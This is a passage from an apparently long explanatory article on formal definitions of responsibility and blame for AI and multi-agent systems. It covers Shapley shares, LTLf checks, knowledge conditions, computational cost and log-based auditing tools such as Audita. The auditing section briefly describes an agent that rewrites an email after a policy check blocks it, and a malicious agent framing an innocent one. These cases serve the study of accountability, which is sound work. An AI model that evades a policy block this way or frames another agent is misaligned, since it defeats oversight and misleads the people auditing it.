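With the original probabilities, the equilibrium is different. Vehicle 1 earns 3 by braking and 2 by not braking, and braking also makes a crash less likely, so it always brakes. Vehicle 2 earns 1 by braking and 3 by not braking, and loses 1 in a crash. Its two options then compare as follows:

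- If it brakes, its expected reward is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, and its share of responsibility is 0.
- If it doesn't brake, its expected reward is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. Its share is 0.08, which costs 0.8 at a weight of 10 and leaves a utility of 2.

So vehicle 2 doesn't brake, and would do so only if the weight exceeded 24. Its bad brakes keep its share of responsibility small, so the penalty gives it little reason to brake.

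An earlier version of this approach, *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025), defines active and passive responsibility as ratios of probabilities, without Shapley values. Passive responsibility is the probability of avoiding the outcome when the other agents keep to the plan, divided by the total probability of avoiding it.

In their example, two agents can each try to catch a ball or leave it. If both try, they collide, and if neither does, the ball drops. Suppose each tries half the time, and the plan being examined is that both try. Three of the four equally likely combinations avoid a collision, and in one of these only the first agent has departed from the plan. The first agent's degree of passive responsibility for the collision is therefore 1/3.

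When Mu and colleagues consider only responsibility for a collision or a dropped ball, they find an equilibrium in which one agent catches the ball and the other leaves it. This is a good result for both agents, but they could equally well swap roles. As with the two cars at the junction, a concern for responsibility does not determine which agent should take which role.

The degree of responsibility also depends on what the analyst measures. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) compares three measures: the proportion of possible histories, their total probability, and their entropy, which reflects how fast the number of histories grows with their length. The three give different results in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each agent cooperates 75% of the time.

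They introduced the entropy measure because probabilities can fail to show differences over long periods. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and has to succeed either at every step or at least once in every hundred steps. The second task is far easier, but as the number of steps grows without limit, the probability of never failing tends to 0 for both. Entropy distinguishes the two. For a single harm with known odds, though, probability seems the more natural measure, since counting histories gives rare and common histories equal weight.

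### Games in which chance is a player

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) also uses Shapley values, but for games in the form of a tree. Players move in sequence and may not know all the earlier moves. A player called Nature may also make random moves. A label at the end of each branch shows whether the harm occurred.

They define three kinds of responsibility for groups. In each case, only the smallest groups that meet the condition count:

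- **Forward responsibility**: the group has a joint strategy that guarantees from the start that no harm will occur.
- **Strategic backward responsibility**: at some point in the actual course of events, the group could have guaranteed this, given what it knew.
- **Causal backward responsibility**: the group could have avoided the harm with a different strategy, if the other players' strategies and Nature's recorded choices stay fixed.

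An individual's share is the Shapley value of a game in which a group scores 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise. Checking whether a given group is responsible takes polynomial time in the size of the tree. Computing an individual's share is harder, because it can involve every possible group.

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and exactly one rifle, chosen at random, has a live bullet. None of them knows which. Only all ten together could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, so each has forward and strategic shares of 1/10. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a causal share of 1.

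Causal shares also depend on how players would have responded to one another. In another example, three accident victims need help, and four bystanders, who can each help one victim, arrive one after another. The first helps and the others don't, so two victims get no help. If the last three would have refused whatever happened, each has a share of 1/3. But suppose the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third could then have saved both remaining victims by helping, so the third's share rises to 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each.

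These shares depend on how many groups a player belongs to, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degree depends only on the smallest set of changes. Suppose a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a second, already loaded gun. To guarantee the prisoner's survival, guard 3 must cooperate with guard 1 or guard 2. A degree based on the smallest group would be 1/2 for all three guards. The Shapley shares are 2/3 for guard 3 and 1/6 for each of the others, which better reflects that guard 3 is indispensable.

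When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Baier and colleagues hold them equally responsible, even though Suzy's rock hits first. They compare the case to two assassins who shoot the same person without knowing about each other, and consider both responsible even if physics determines whose bullet arrives first. This avoids the gap in combined responsibility, where nobody is responsible for the broken bottle, but it ignores who actually broke it.

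The shares don't measure risk, even when Nature is a player. In the treatment example, the adviser cannot guarantee survival, so its forward and strategic shares are 0 even if it chooses A. Its causal share is also 0 if chance acts after the adviser chooses, because the patient might have died under another treatment too. If Nature instead decides beforehand how the patient would respond to each treatment, the adviser is causally responsible for a death whenever another treatment would have worked. Neither model uses the difference between 55% and 10%. Mu and Najib's group values are probabilities, so they do use it. By Mu and Najib's measure, the adviser's share is 0.45 for choosing A, 0.2 for choosing B and 0 for choosing C.

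Later work applies Shapley values to the parts of a single system. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) start from a run that violated a specification and ask which of the system's states were responsible. They choose a set of states and remove every transition that would leave the run from any other state. A state in the set made a difference if the system can now satisfy the specification but could not with that state left out.

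For example, suppose a run passes through states 0, 2 and 4 and then fails. Freeing the choice at state 4 can't prevent the failure, because every path from there leads to it. Freeing the choice at state 2 can, because the system could instead have entered a loop that avoids the failure for ever.

The analyst can assume that states outside the recorded run either help to satisfy the specification or work against it. If they help, only states on the run can be responsible, and for simple specifications their shares of responsibility can be computed in polynomial time. If they work against it, even deciding whether a state has any responsibility is NP-complete. The researchers' tool first searches for the responsible states, which greatly speeds up analysis of large models with few such states. They used it to find an error in a model of a medical laboratory. *Responsibility in Actor-Based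 Systems* (2024) groups states by the actor that controls them, so that each actor gets a share instead of each state.

### What happens to finite traces and temporal formulas

Adding probabilities usually means giving up some of what LTLf can express.

| Model | Probabilities? | Length of the record | How it describes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladyshev and colleagues | Yes | Fixed number of steps | A condition on states, with a "yesterday" operator |
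| Mu and Najib, Mu and colleagues, Mu and Oren | Yes | Finite, up to a bound | "Next" and "until" formulas with a time limit |
| Baier and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Finite | A label at the end of each branch |
| Baier and colleagues, 2025 | No | Infinite | Temporal conditions such as "always" or "infinitely often" |

Gladyshev and colleagues' logic can refer back any fixed number of steps by repeating "yesterday", but it cannot express "at some time in the past". The labels in the 2021 model contain no temporal formula, but a modeller can derive them from an LTLf formula by checking it on every branch of the tree, since each branch corresponds to one complete record. The tree becomes very large for long records.

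The three models with bounded formulas are closest to the LTLf approach, but Mu and his co-authors add another restriction by relying on "memoryless" strategies, which depend only on the current state.

To water in the evening only after a dry morning, a robot needs a state that records the morning's weather. A modeller can add this information by running the outcome's DFA alongside the game, as in the seven-position game for the two-step plant.

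## From causal responsibility to moral blame

A robot can be causally responsible for a dead plant without deserving blame. It may not have known it had water, or it may have had something more important to do. Blame depends on what the agent knew, what excuses it had and what it intended. Researchers have formalised some of these conditions much further than others.

### Knowing what an action will do

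Parker and colleagues give each agent in their planning model a set of starting states that it considers possible, which always includes the true one. An agent bears agentive active responsibility for an outcome if it is actively responsible for that outcome and its plan guarantees the outcome from every starting state it considers possible, whatever the other agents do.

Suppose the robot cannot tell whether its water tank is full. The tank is in fact full, and the robot waters the plant in the morning. The robot is actively responsible for the plant getting water, because its plan guaranteed this. But it did not know that the plan would work, since the tank might have been empty. Its responsibility is therefore causal and not agentive.

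For passive responsibility, the agent only has to know that its plan might let the outcome happen. In this model, it always knows this about any outcome that does happen, because it never rules out the true starting state or any plan of the other agents. The causal and agentive versions of passive responsibility are therefore the same. A robot that has a full tank but leaves the plant dry is passively responsible in both senses, even if it thought the tank was probably empty.

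This result depends on the model's assumptions, which rule out innocent ignorance. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives the example of a hotel guest who turns on a light and causes a short circuit. The guest is not responsible because they could not have known this would happen. In Parker and colleagues' model, the faulty wiring would be part of the true starting state, so the guest would have to consider it possible and would bear agentive passive responsibility. Parker and colleagues say it would be more intuitive to require that the outcome was reasonably likely from the agent's point of view, but their model has no probabilities.

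The active form has the opposite problem, because it requires certainty. A poisoner who is 99% sure that the dose is lethal does not "know" this in the model's sense. Philosophers usually require less than certainty, and tend to analyse awareness and foresight as true belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*.

### Knowing which action would help

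An agent can know that some action would prevent a harm without knowing which one. Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of a safe. Someone may know that a correct password exists and still be unable to open the door. They therefore require the agent to have known, of one particular action, that it would prevent the harm. For a single agent *a* and a harm φ, the condition is:

φ ∧ Y ∃δ Kₐ [δ] ¬φ

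Y means "one step earlier", Kₐ means "*a* knows that", and [δ] means "after every way of carrying out action δ". The order of ∃δ and Kₐ matters because, if Kₐ came first, the agent would only need to know that some action would work, and that action could differ from one possible state to another. A uniform strategy chooses the same action in all the states an agent cannot tell apart.

Suppose the robot has two unlabelled taps, one with fresh water and one with salt water that would kill the plant. It uses neither, and the plant dies. The robot knew that one tap would have saved the plant, but not which one, so it is not responsible under this condition.

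An agent could exploit this by choosing to stay ignorant. Gladyshev and colleagues show how to extend their condition over two steps, and the longer version covers some of these cases:

φ ∧ Y Y ∃δ Kₐ [δ] ∃δ′ Kₐ [δ′] ¬φ

The condition is that, two steps ago, the agent knew of an action after which it would know how to prevent the harm. The robot meets this condition if it could have tested the taps in the morning and watered in the evening, even though by evening it did not know which tap to use.

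A group is responsible only if every member knows which joint action would work. Two people who each know half the password to a safe are therefore not responsible for leaving it shut, although they could open it by pooling what they know. Gladyshev and colleagues consider pooled knowledge too weak a basis for blame. They consider common knowledge, where everyone also knows that everyone knows, and so on, too strong a requirement.

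The LTLf definitions do not include hidden facts, since the agent sees every past move and is unsure only about how the environment will respond. A modeller can still represent the password by letting the environment's strategy determine which codes would open the safe. If the agent has one attempt, every code is a best-effort choice, because any of them might be the only one that works. An agent who guesses wrong bears weak but not strong passive responsibility for the safe staying shut. An agent who doesn't try bears both, because any guess dominates doing nothing.

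Under the knowledge condition, neither agent is responsible. If a child is locked in the safe and a wrong guess has no penalty, the strong form seems to give the better answer.

### Braham and van Hees's conditions

The strong form builds on a philosophical account of when an agent had a fair chance to act differently. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, hold that an agent is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if:

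1. its conduct resulted from a suitably autonomous choice;
2. its conduct was a causal factor in the outcome;
3. it had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

Contributive responsibility comes from the account of the second condition in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. The 2012 version uses the term "avoidance potential" for the idea that others could reasonably demand that the agent act otherwise.

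Braham and van Hees's causal condition applies to omissions too, so it needs a limit on whose omissions count. If someone promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies, it would have lived if that person had watered it, but also if the Queen of England had. Braham and van Hees avoid blaming the Queen by leaving her out of the game. The modeller therefore decides whom to judge before applying any of the conditions.

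Beckers restates the last two conditions in terms of causes and probabilities. The causal condition is the same as the test for contributive responsibility. The agent must also have believed that some other action was less likely to *cause* the outcome.

Braham and van Hees's example of two assassins shows why the second requirement refers to causing the outcome. Both shoot at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Neither could have saved the victim, so neither is passively responsible. But each could have avoided being a cause of the death by not shooting, and both are responsible under Braham and van Hees's conditions.

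Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed a measure of blameworthiness that, as Beckers describes it, depends on the probability of the outcome itself. The two approaches disagree if each assassin is certain that the other will shoot. The victim is then certain to die whatever either assassin does, so neither has made the death more likely and neither is blameworthy on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure.

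Beckers combines the two ideas by requiring an agent first to minimise the probability of the outcome and then, where possible, the probability of causing it. An assassin who shoots when he is sure that his partner's shot would kill the victim anyway meets the first requirement but fails the second, so he is responsible. This verdict seems right, since otherwise each assassin could cite the other's reliability as a defence.

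### Is a dominated choice inexcusable?

De Giacomo and colleagues use dominance instead of "reasonable opportunity", so an agent with a dominated strategy is not excused by not knowing what the environment would do.

Dominance covers one kind of excuse, though it excuses agents too easily in some cases, as the choice between three medical treatments showed. It doesn't cover several other excuses.

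Blame also depends on what the agent would have had to give up to prevent the harm, which strong passive responsibility ignores. Suppose the robot leaves the plant dry because it is carrying a child out of a fire. If only the plant counts, watering it dominates not watering it, so the robot bears strong passive responsibility. The later definition of liability by Parker and colleagues avoids this result by considering all the agent's values. If the child's safety ranks above the plant, watering the plant no longer dominates, and the robot has an excuse.

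But counting the agent's own values can excuse too much. Braham and van Hees discuss the tragedy of the commons, in which herders share a pasture. Each herder does better financially by not reducing his herd, whatever the others do, and together they destroy the pasture. Suppose a herder ranks profit above the pasture. Reducing his herd would always cost him profit, so it never dominates, and he is never liable for the damage. To prevent this, the test has to use values that others could reasonably demand he act on. Parker and colleagues leave the choice of values outside their model.

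Another excuse is limited reasoning. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that an agent with a dominated strategy has "certainly envisaged" a case where the dominating strategy would have been better. That would be true of an agent with unlimited time to think, but checking whether a strategy is best-effort can take doubly exponential time, so a real robot may be unable to discover in time that its strategy is dominated.

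The agent may also know less than the modeller. If evenings are always dry, never watering is a dominated strategy when the goal is exactly one watering. If E included this fact, a robot that never watered would bear strong responsibility even if nobody had told it about the dry evenings. To judge excuses, an investigator should therefore compare strategies under a specification of what the robot knew at dawn, and use a separate specification for how the weather could actually behave.

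Parker and colleagues suggest that an excuse may reduce an agent's responsibility without removing it. They therefore advise agents to minimise both the responsibility they would have no excuse for and the responsibility they would bear if excuses were ignored.

### Frankfurt's objection

Passive responsibility requires an alternative that would have avoided the outcome. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* argues that moral responsibility doesn't require one. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and will make him do it, but only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Black played no part in what happened, so Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible.

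A similar case can arise with the plant. Suppose it cannot rain, and a technician who wants the plant to die will cut off the water if the robot tries to use it. The robot never tries, so the technician never acts, and the plant stays dry. The verdict depends on where the technician's plan appears in the model.

| What the model includes | Actively responsible? | Passively responsible? |
|---|---|---|
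| E lets the technician interfere or not, and the investigator doesn't know his plan | Yes | Yes, weak and strong |
| E lets the technician interfere or not, and the investigator learns that he would have | Yes | No |
| E requires the technician to interfere whenever the robot tries | No | No |

Active responsibility matches Frankfurt's verdict in the first two rows. The robot's strategy guaranteed a dry plant, and the outcome was avoidable with a different robot strategy and a different technician. Passive responsibility keeps the technician's strategy fixed, so the robot is not passively responsible once his backup plan is taken into account. It is passively responsible in the first row only because that plan isn't in the record. In the third row, the robot behaved as it did in the first two, but it is not responsible in either sense because a dry plant was inevitable.

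Braham and van Hees say that their theory does assign responsibility in Frankfurt's example. The focus on causing suggests how this could work in cases with a backup. Suppose the robot poisons the plant, and the technician would have done so if the robot had not. If the robot had held back, the plant would still have died, but from the technician's poison.

In Frankfurt's own example, however, Black would have made Jones himself perform the action. Some philosophers reply that Jones still had an alternative, because he could have failed to do it *on his own*. John Martin Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and argues that they are too slight to explain why anyone is responsible. For a machine, the difference between acting on its own and being made to act can be described with Beckers's version of the control condition, under which an action is under an AI system's control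 if it results from the correct operation of its program. A robot that poisons a plant by following its program meets this condition, but one that a technician has hijacked does not.

Robert Kane and David Widerker ask instead how Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes determinism, which many of Frankfurt's opponents think would rule out responsibility anyway. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. This objection has little force in the robot's case, because a technician can read the program and predict what the robot will do, and the formal definitions don't require undetermined choices.

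Another reply is to defend a weaker principle. Van Inwagen (2025) argues in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that people are responsible for what they have done only if, on at least one occasion, they could have acted otherwise. Jones may meet this condition because of an earlier choice, even if Black had removed every alternative by the time Jones acted.

Passive responsibility also takes earlier choices into account, but only those that could have affected the outcome. If the technician does not arrive until noon, the robot could have watered the plant in the morning, so it is passively responsible for the dry plant even if the investigator knows the technician's plan.

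### Intention

Suppose two robots follow the strategy of never watering the plant. One does this to save its battery, and the other does it to kill the plant. Their strategies and records are identical, so they are equally responsible under every LTLf definition. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what each robot was trying to achieve.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention using the agent's probabilities and its preferences over outcomes. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. The first robot would have saved its battery even if the plant had been sure to survive, so it did not intend the plant's death. The second robot would have had no reason to withhold water in that case, so it did intend the plant's death. Parker and colleagues mention intention as a possible extension of their planning model.

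STIT logic takes a different approach, based on the legal idea of *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. Criminal law distinguishes doing something knowingly from doing it recklessly, and for strict-liability offences the state of mind doesn't matter. Jan Broersen's *Deontic epistemic stit logic distinguishing modes of mens rea* (2011) combines operators for action, knowledge and obligation, so that different modes correspond to violating different obligations. For example, a robot that unknowingly gives the plant salt water violates an obligation not to harm it, but not an obligation not to harm it knowingly. Agentive active responsibility is close to the "knowingly" mode, since it requires the agent to know that its plan guarantees the outcome.

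### Why the formal work stops before blame

The two groups behind the LTLf definitions, Parker and colleagues and Mu and Najib, both avoid defining moral responsibility because its criteria are disputed. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* covers only causal responsibility.

Parker and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires agentive responsibility. This is plausible for the consequences of an agent's own actions, but Beckers points out that some responsibility comes from a role. For example, a captain is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, including things the captain didn't cause or know about.

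Beckers defines moral responsibility for outcomes, which the LTLf work does not, but neither defines blame. He argues that blame also depends on whether the outcome was bad, whether it was worse than what would otherwise have happened, and what the agent would have had to sacrifice to avoid it. Parker and colleagues' ranked values could supply some of this information, but the LTLf checks for a single outcome do not take it as input.

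It is also unclear what blaming an artificial agent would involve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to hold people responsible is to respond to them in ways that judging them responsible makes appropriate, often with praise or blame. Braham and van Hees assume agents who can reflect on their own beliefs and desires, and they say one purpose of blame is to change people's attitudes and so their future behaviour.

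Beckers requires much less for control, only that the program runs correctly. A robot could therefore be morally responsible in his sense without being an appropriate target for blame. He suggests building AI systems to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes, which would influence their behaviour directly. His condition also excludes malfunctions. If a valve jams and the robot floods the plant, the flood did not result from its program running correctly, and an investigator would have to look at whoever built or maintained the valve.

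## Running the checks on real AI agents

A two-step day has only sixteen possible records, so anyone can check the plant example by hand. For longer tasks, the amount of computation a check needs depends mainly on which of its inputs grows.

### What each check costs

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* gives a separate cost for each input, with the others held fixed.

| Check | Outcome | Environment specification | Agent's strategy | Record |
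|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active responsibility | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial | Not used |
| Weak passive, anticipated | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial | Not used |
| Strong passive, anticipated | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial | Not used |
| Weak passive, attributed | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Strong passive, attributed | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial |

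A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, though the program may take exponential time. Problems in 2EXPTIME can take far longer, up to an exponential of an exponential. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem there. No algorithm for a 2EXPTIME-complete problem is fast in the worst case.

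The difference between the two classes comes from the automata. The checks for active and weak passive responsibility need only an NFA for the outcome, and they can generate each state when the search reaches it instead of storing the whole automaton. The search stores only its current state and the number of steps taken. Each state is a set of subformulas, so storing it takes one bit per subformula. Both checks therefore stay within PSPACE for the outcome.

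Solving a game requires a DFA, which adds the second exponential. Every check solves a game for the environment specification E, and the strong form solves another for the outcome. (The last row of the table holds for strong responsibility as defined, although the published algorithm actually decides the weak form.)

Processing the record takes little computation, so long logs are not the main obstacle. Processing E takes much more, but E should change less often than the incidents under investigation, and an investigator could build its DFA once and reuse it. The computation is polynomial in the size of the strategy, but a strategy produced by a synthesis tool can be as large as the game the tool solved, and that game may be doubly exponential in the size of the goal.

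### Fixed plans and standard planners

The checks are much easier when every agent follows a fixed plan. Parker and colleagues place them in lower complexity classes, most of them defined using NP. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly verify a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard.

| Responsibility under fixed plans | Attribution | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | NP-complete | NP-complete |
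| Active | Two questions to an NP solver | Polynomially many questions |
| Agentive active | Polynomially many questions | Polynomially many questions |
| Contributive | Guess a group, then question an NP solver | NP-complete |

Only the entries marked "complete" are exact. The others are upper limits.

For passive responsibility, the proposed solution is an alternative plan. An agent with two possible moves at each of 20 steps has about a million plans, but testing one only takes running the 20 steps and checking the outcome. The other agents' plans don't depend on what this agent does, so each alternative leads to a single record.

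Contributive responsibility seems harder to attribute than to anticipate. Attributing it after the event may require checking exponentially many groups. An agent anticipates contributive responsibility under the same plans as passive responsibility, so a check made beforehand can test for passive responsibility instead.

Parker and colleagues also show how to express the checks in PDDL, the standard input language for planning programs. Suppose that, of the two agents who should each lift a table, only the second does. One planning problem confirms that the goal failed. In another, the second agent's actions are fixed and the planner searches for a plan that achieves the goal. If it finds one, the first agent is passively responsible.

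To check anticipated passive responsibility, the encoding duplicates every object and runs two copies of the world side by side. The other agents must act identically in both copies, while the agent being checked follows its plan in one and may do anything in the other. CheckDom compares two traces in much the same way. If the agent is unsure of the starting state, the planner must solve one such problem for each possibility.

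PDDL cannot nest temporal operators, so it cannot express the formula for exactly one watering. A modeller could work around this by storing the number of waterings in the state. Parker and colleagues expect PDDL to cover most outcomes that people would care about in practice.

### Running times, and the missing checker

Existing LTLf synthesis tools build the same kinds of automata and solve similar games, so their running times give a rough idea of how long a checker would take. De Giacomo and colleagues tested Isabel, an incremental synthesis tool that computes a new strategy whenever a running agent receives another goal. In one benchmark, an agent waters several plants, rain may also fall, and each new goal requires keeping a plant alive for three days longer than the previous goal did. In another, the agent maintains a binary counter.

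| Benchmark | Goals added within an hour | Average time per goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 plant | 30 of 30 | 9.1 seconds |
| 5 plants | 19 of 30 | 29.9 seconds |
| 10 plants | 15 of 30 | 42.1 seconds |
| 8-bit counter | 19 of 30 | 14.6 seconds |
| 9-bit counter | 0 of 30 | None added |

These tests ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The averages cover only goals that were also added by a slower version of Isabel, which rebuilt its automata for every new goal. With the 9-bit counter, Isabel ran out of time while building the first DFA. Across all the benchmarks, the slower version added 692 of 1,230 goals, while Isabel, which kept the old automata, added 892. This supports the idea of building the DFA for E only once.

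Cao and colleagues tested four methods on 1,145 specifications from a synthesis competition. Each specification listed between 2 and 50 goals that no strategy could guarantee together, and the methods searched for a strategy that achieved as many as possible. Each method solved between 1,005 and 1,060 specifications, with a limit of five minutes per specification. Some of the failures came from the large number of possible combinations of goals. For example, there are 4,845 ways to achieve exactly 16 goals out of 20.

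Neither tool assesses responsibility, but CheckBE would mostly need the same automata and games, so it should be practical for models of this size. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* contains algorithms and proofs but reports no implementation, and Parker and colleagues left a full planner version to future work. Researchers have built tools for related questions, including Baier and colleagues' tool for dividing responsibility among a system's states.

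The closest experiment is a small simulation in Parker's *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*. Two agents each chose one of four actions, and the program randomly chose which of four values each pair of actions would satisfy. It ran 100,000 rounds for each pairing of agent types. One type tried to minimise the worst set of failures it could be responsible for at once, while an "optimistic" type aimed for its best possible outcome.

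When both agents had the same values, two responsibility-minimising agents scored an average of 21.9, and two optimistic agents averaged 33.2. With a partner that acted at random, the responsibility-minimising agent scored 13.7 and the optimistic agent 9.0. A central planner that chose both agents' actions scored 48.5. So in this setting, anticipating responsibility helped an agent cope with an erratic partner but made it worse at coordinating with a sensible one. The plans were only one step long, so the simulation did not test strategies or outcomes that unfold over time.

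### What a language-model agent doesn't supply

The algorithms for active and strong passive responsibility require the agent's strategy to be given as a machine with a manageable number of states. A language-model agent has no such description. Its next action can depend on everything it has read, and there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of just 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Many agents also choose their output partly at random, so the same history can lead to different actions.

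Weak passive responsibility avoids this problem after the event, because it gives agents with the same record the same verdict. An investigator needs the record, the outcome, E and a list of the moves that were open to the agent. For the other forms, the investigator could run the agent again in different circumstances, but this would only sample its strategy.

E is hard to specify for every form, because a deployed agent deals with websites, users and other agents, and there is no agreed formula for how they respond. Setting E to "true" assumes nothing about them, but then almost any failure counts as avoidable, as in the plant example when it may rain at any time.

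Someone also has to translate log entries into atoms. To check an outcome such as "the agent emailed customer data without approval", they need a log that shows what the email contained and whether anyone approved it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies rules of this kind and allows three answers: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log has too little information to decide. The third answer applies whenever the log omits a field that the rule depends on, however many events the log contains.

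LTLf has no value for "unknown" and treats any atom absent from a step as false. If the system failed to log an approval, the check would therefore treat the approval as never given. Nian and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to tell these cases apart from logs, and they suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a task.

Logs can also leave out moves. In one of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent evaded the policy. The LTLf check would also misidentify the decision points the agent had passed.

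### Recovering who delegated to whom

When agents delegate work, the program that carries out an action may not be the one that decided on it. Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. A log that shows only B's call omits A's role and the choice of skill.

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of attribution. *Attribution completeness* is the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of delegation. *Attribution chain depth* is the average length of the recovered chains. A system where every action has a short but complete chain would score high on completeness and low on depth, so Nian and colleagues treat depth as descriptive and don't require a minimum.

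Better logging seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run and writes signed records of them. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. But Aegis mainly records the immediate caller, so it only partly solves the problem of delegation.

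If the logs are missing, the agents' output may still show which agent wrote what. Another method that Nian and colleagues describe adds a hidden statistical signal to each agent's text, which an auditor with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of the text to the correct agent. After the researchers removed all identifying information, agent-level attribution was correct only 21–24% of the time, though other methods reached at most about 4%. The method recovers the order of the passages in the final output, but not which agents communicated with each other.

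Even a complete chain shows only who took part. An investigator can't learn from it whether the outcome would have been different if A had given the task to someone else. In the terms used for the plant robot, the chain improves the record but does not supply E or the alternatives.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Other researchers work on a narrower problem than giving a full account of responsibility. They try to identify, from the log of a failed task, the agent and the step that caused the failure. The best-known benchmark, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 logs. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best methods that use a language model as judge named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

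Later methods rely less on reading the log. Some researchers insert faults into working systems and use the results to train a model to find faults. Others change one step at a time and calculate whether the task would then have succeeded. This resembles the but-for test and has the same trouble with overdetermination.

Du and Chen also question the labels. In 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent with a supervisory role, such as a verifier, raised no objection during the decisive error but was not the agent labelled responsible. Whether its silence contributed to the failure depends on what it was supposed to do, which logs don't usually state. A method could therefore match every label and still miss an agent that should have stopped the failure.

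### Grading causes from a signed log

Du and Chen's own system, Audita, reports degrees of responsibility instead of a single culprit. Each agent signs its messages, names the earlier messages it is acting on, and declares what effect it intends. After a harm, the system works as follows:

1. The operator states the outcome as a condition on the recorded events.
2. Audita follows the citations back to find the messages that could have led to it.
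3. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, which deals with preemption.
4. It looks for the smallest set of messages whose change would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some others fixed. Each message in this set gets the grade 1 / (messages changed + messages held fixed).
5. It runs the events again with those changes, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set amount.
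6. It checks whether each agent broke a registered duty. Only an agent that both broke a duty and helped cause the harm is culpable.

If two robots each send a command that is enough on its own to flood the plant, preventing the flood means changing both commands, so each robot gets a grade of 1/2. This follows Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Audita can also count an omission as a cause, but only when the agent had a registered duty to act. A robot that never waters the plant can therefore be a cause of its death only if watering was its job.

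The replay in step 5 replaces an environment specification. The LTLf check must consider every response that E permits, but a replay shows what the environment actually does after a different move. An exact replay requires fixed model weights, a controlled environment and known random seeds. Even processing several requests at once can change the result slightly. For models that a company hosts on its own servers, Audita can only repeat the run many times and report a statistical estimate.

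Du and Chen tested the system on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined their answers and a verifier. The researchers inserted faults and measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Error on mathematics teams | Average error on simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
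| Language model as judge | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |

The first Audita score comes from a version that is not given the correct answers to the problems, as in normal use. By the correct grades, both a solver and the agent that combined the answers were at fault in 138 of the 145 failures, so a method that names only one agent could not have been fully right in those cases.

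The second column comes from CulpaBench, a benchmark that Du and Chen built from the patterns in 42 public records of robot accidents. It has more than 1,000 simulated incidents, with cases of overdetermination, preemption, omission and delegation. On 300 further accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, while the language-model judges blamed someone every time, even though they were told they could answer "none".

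The perfect score shows that Audita applies its definition of responsibility accurately to small simulated incidents. It doesn't show that people would agree with the verdicts, because the correct grades follow the same definition. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Whoever registers the duties therefore has the same sort of influence here as whoever writes E has over an LTLf verdict.

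Duties protect innocent agents from one kind of framing. Suppose a malicious agent gives a harmful command only when it has received an ordinary message from an innocent one. The harm would not have happened without that message, so a replay correctly identifies the message as a cause, with a grade of 1. Du and Chen prove that an agent that kept to its duties can never be found culpable in this way if the agents' signing keys are secure.

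This protection also covers an agent that follows every rule but causes harm through an honest mistake. Du and Chen prove that where such mistakes are possible, no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. Audita also cannot detect influence that bypasses the recorded messages, such as changes to a shared file.

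### The Hugging Face break-in

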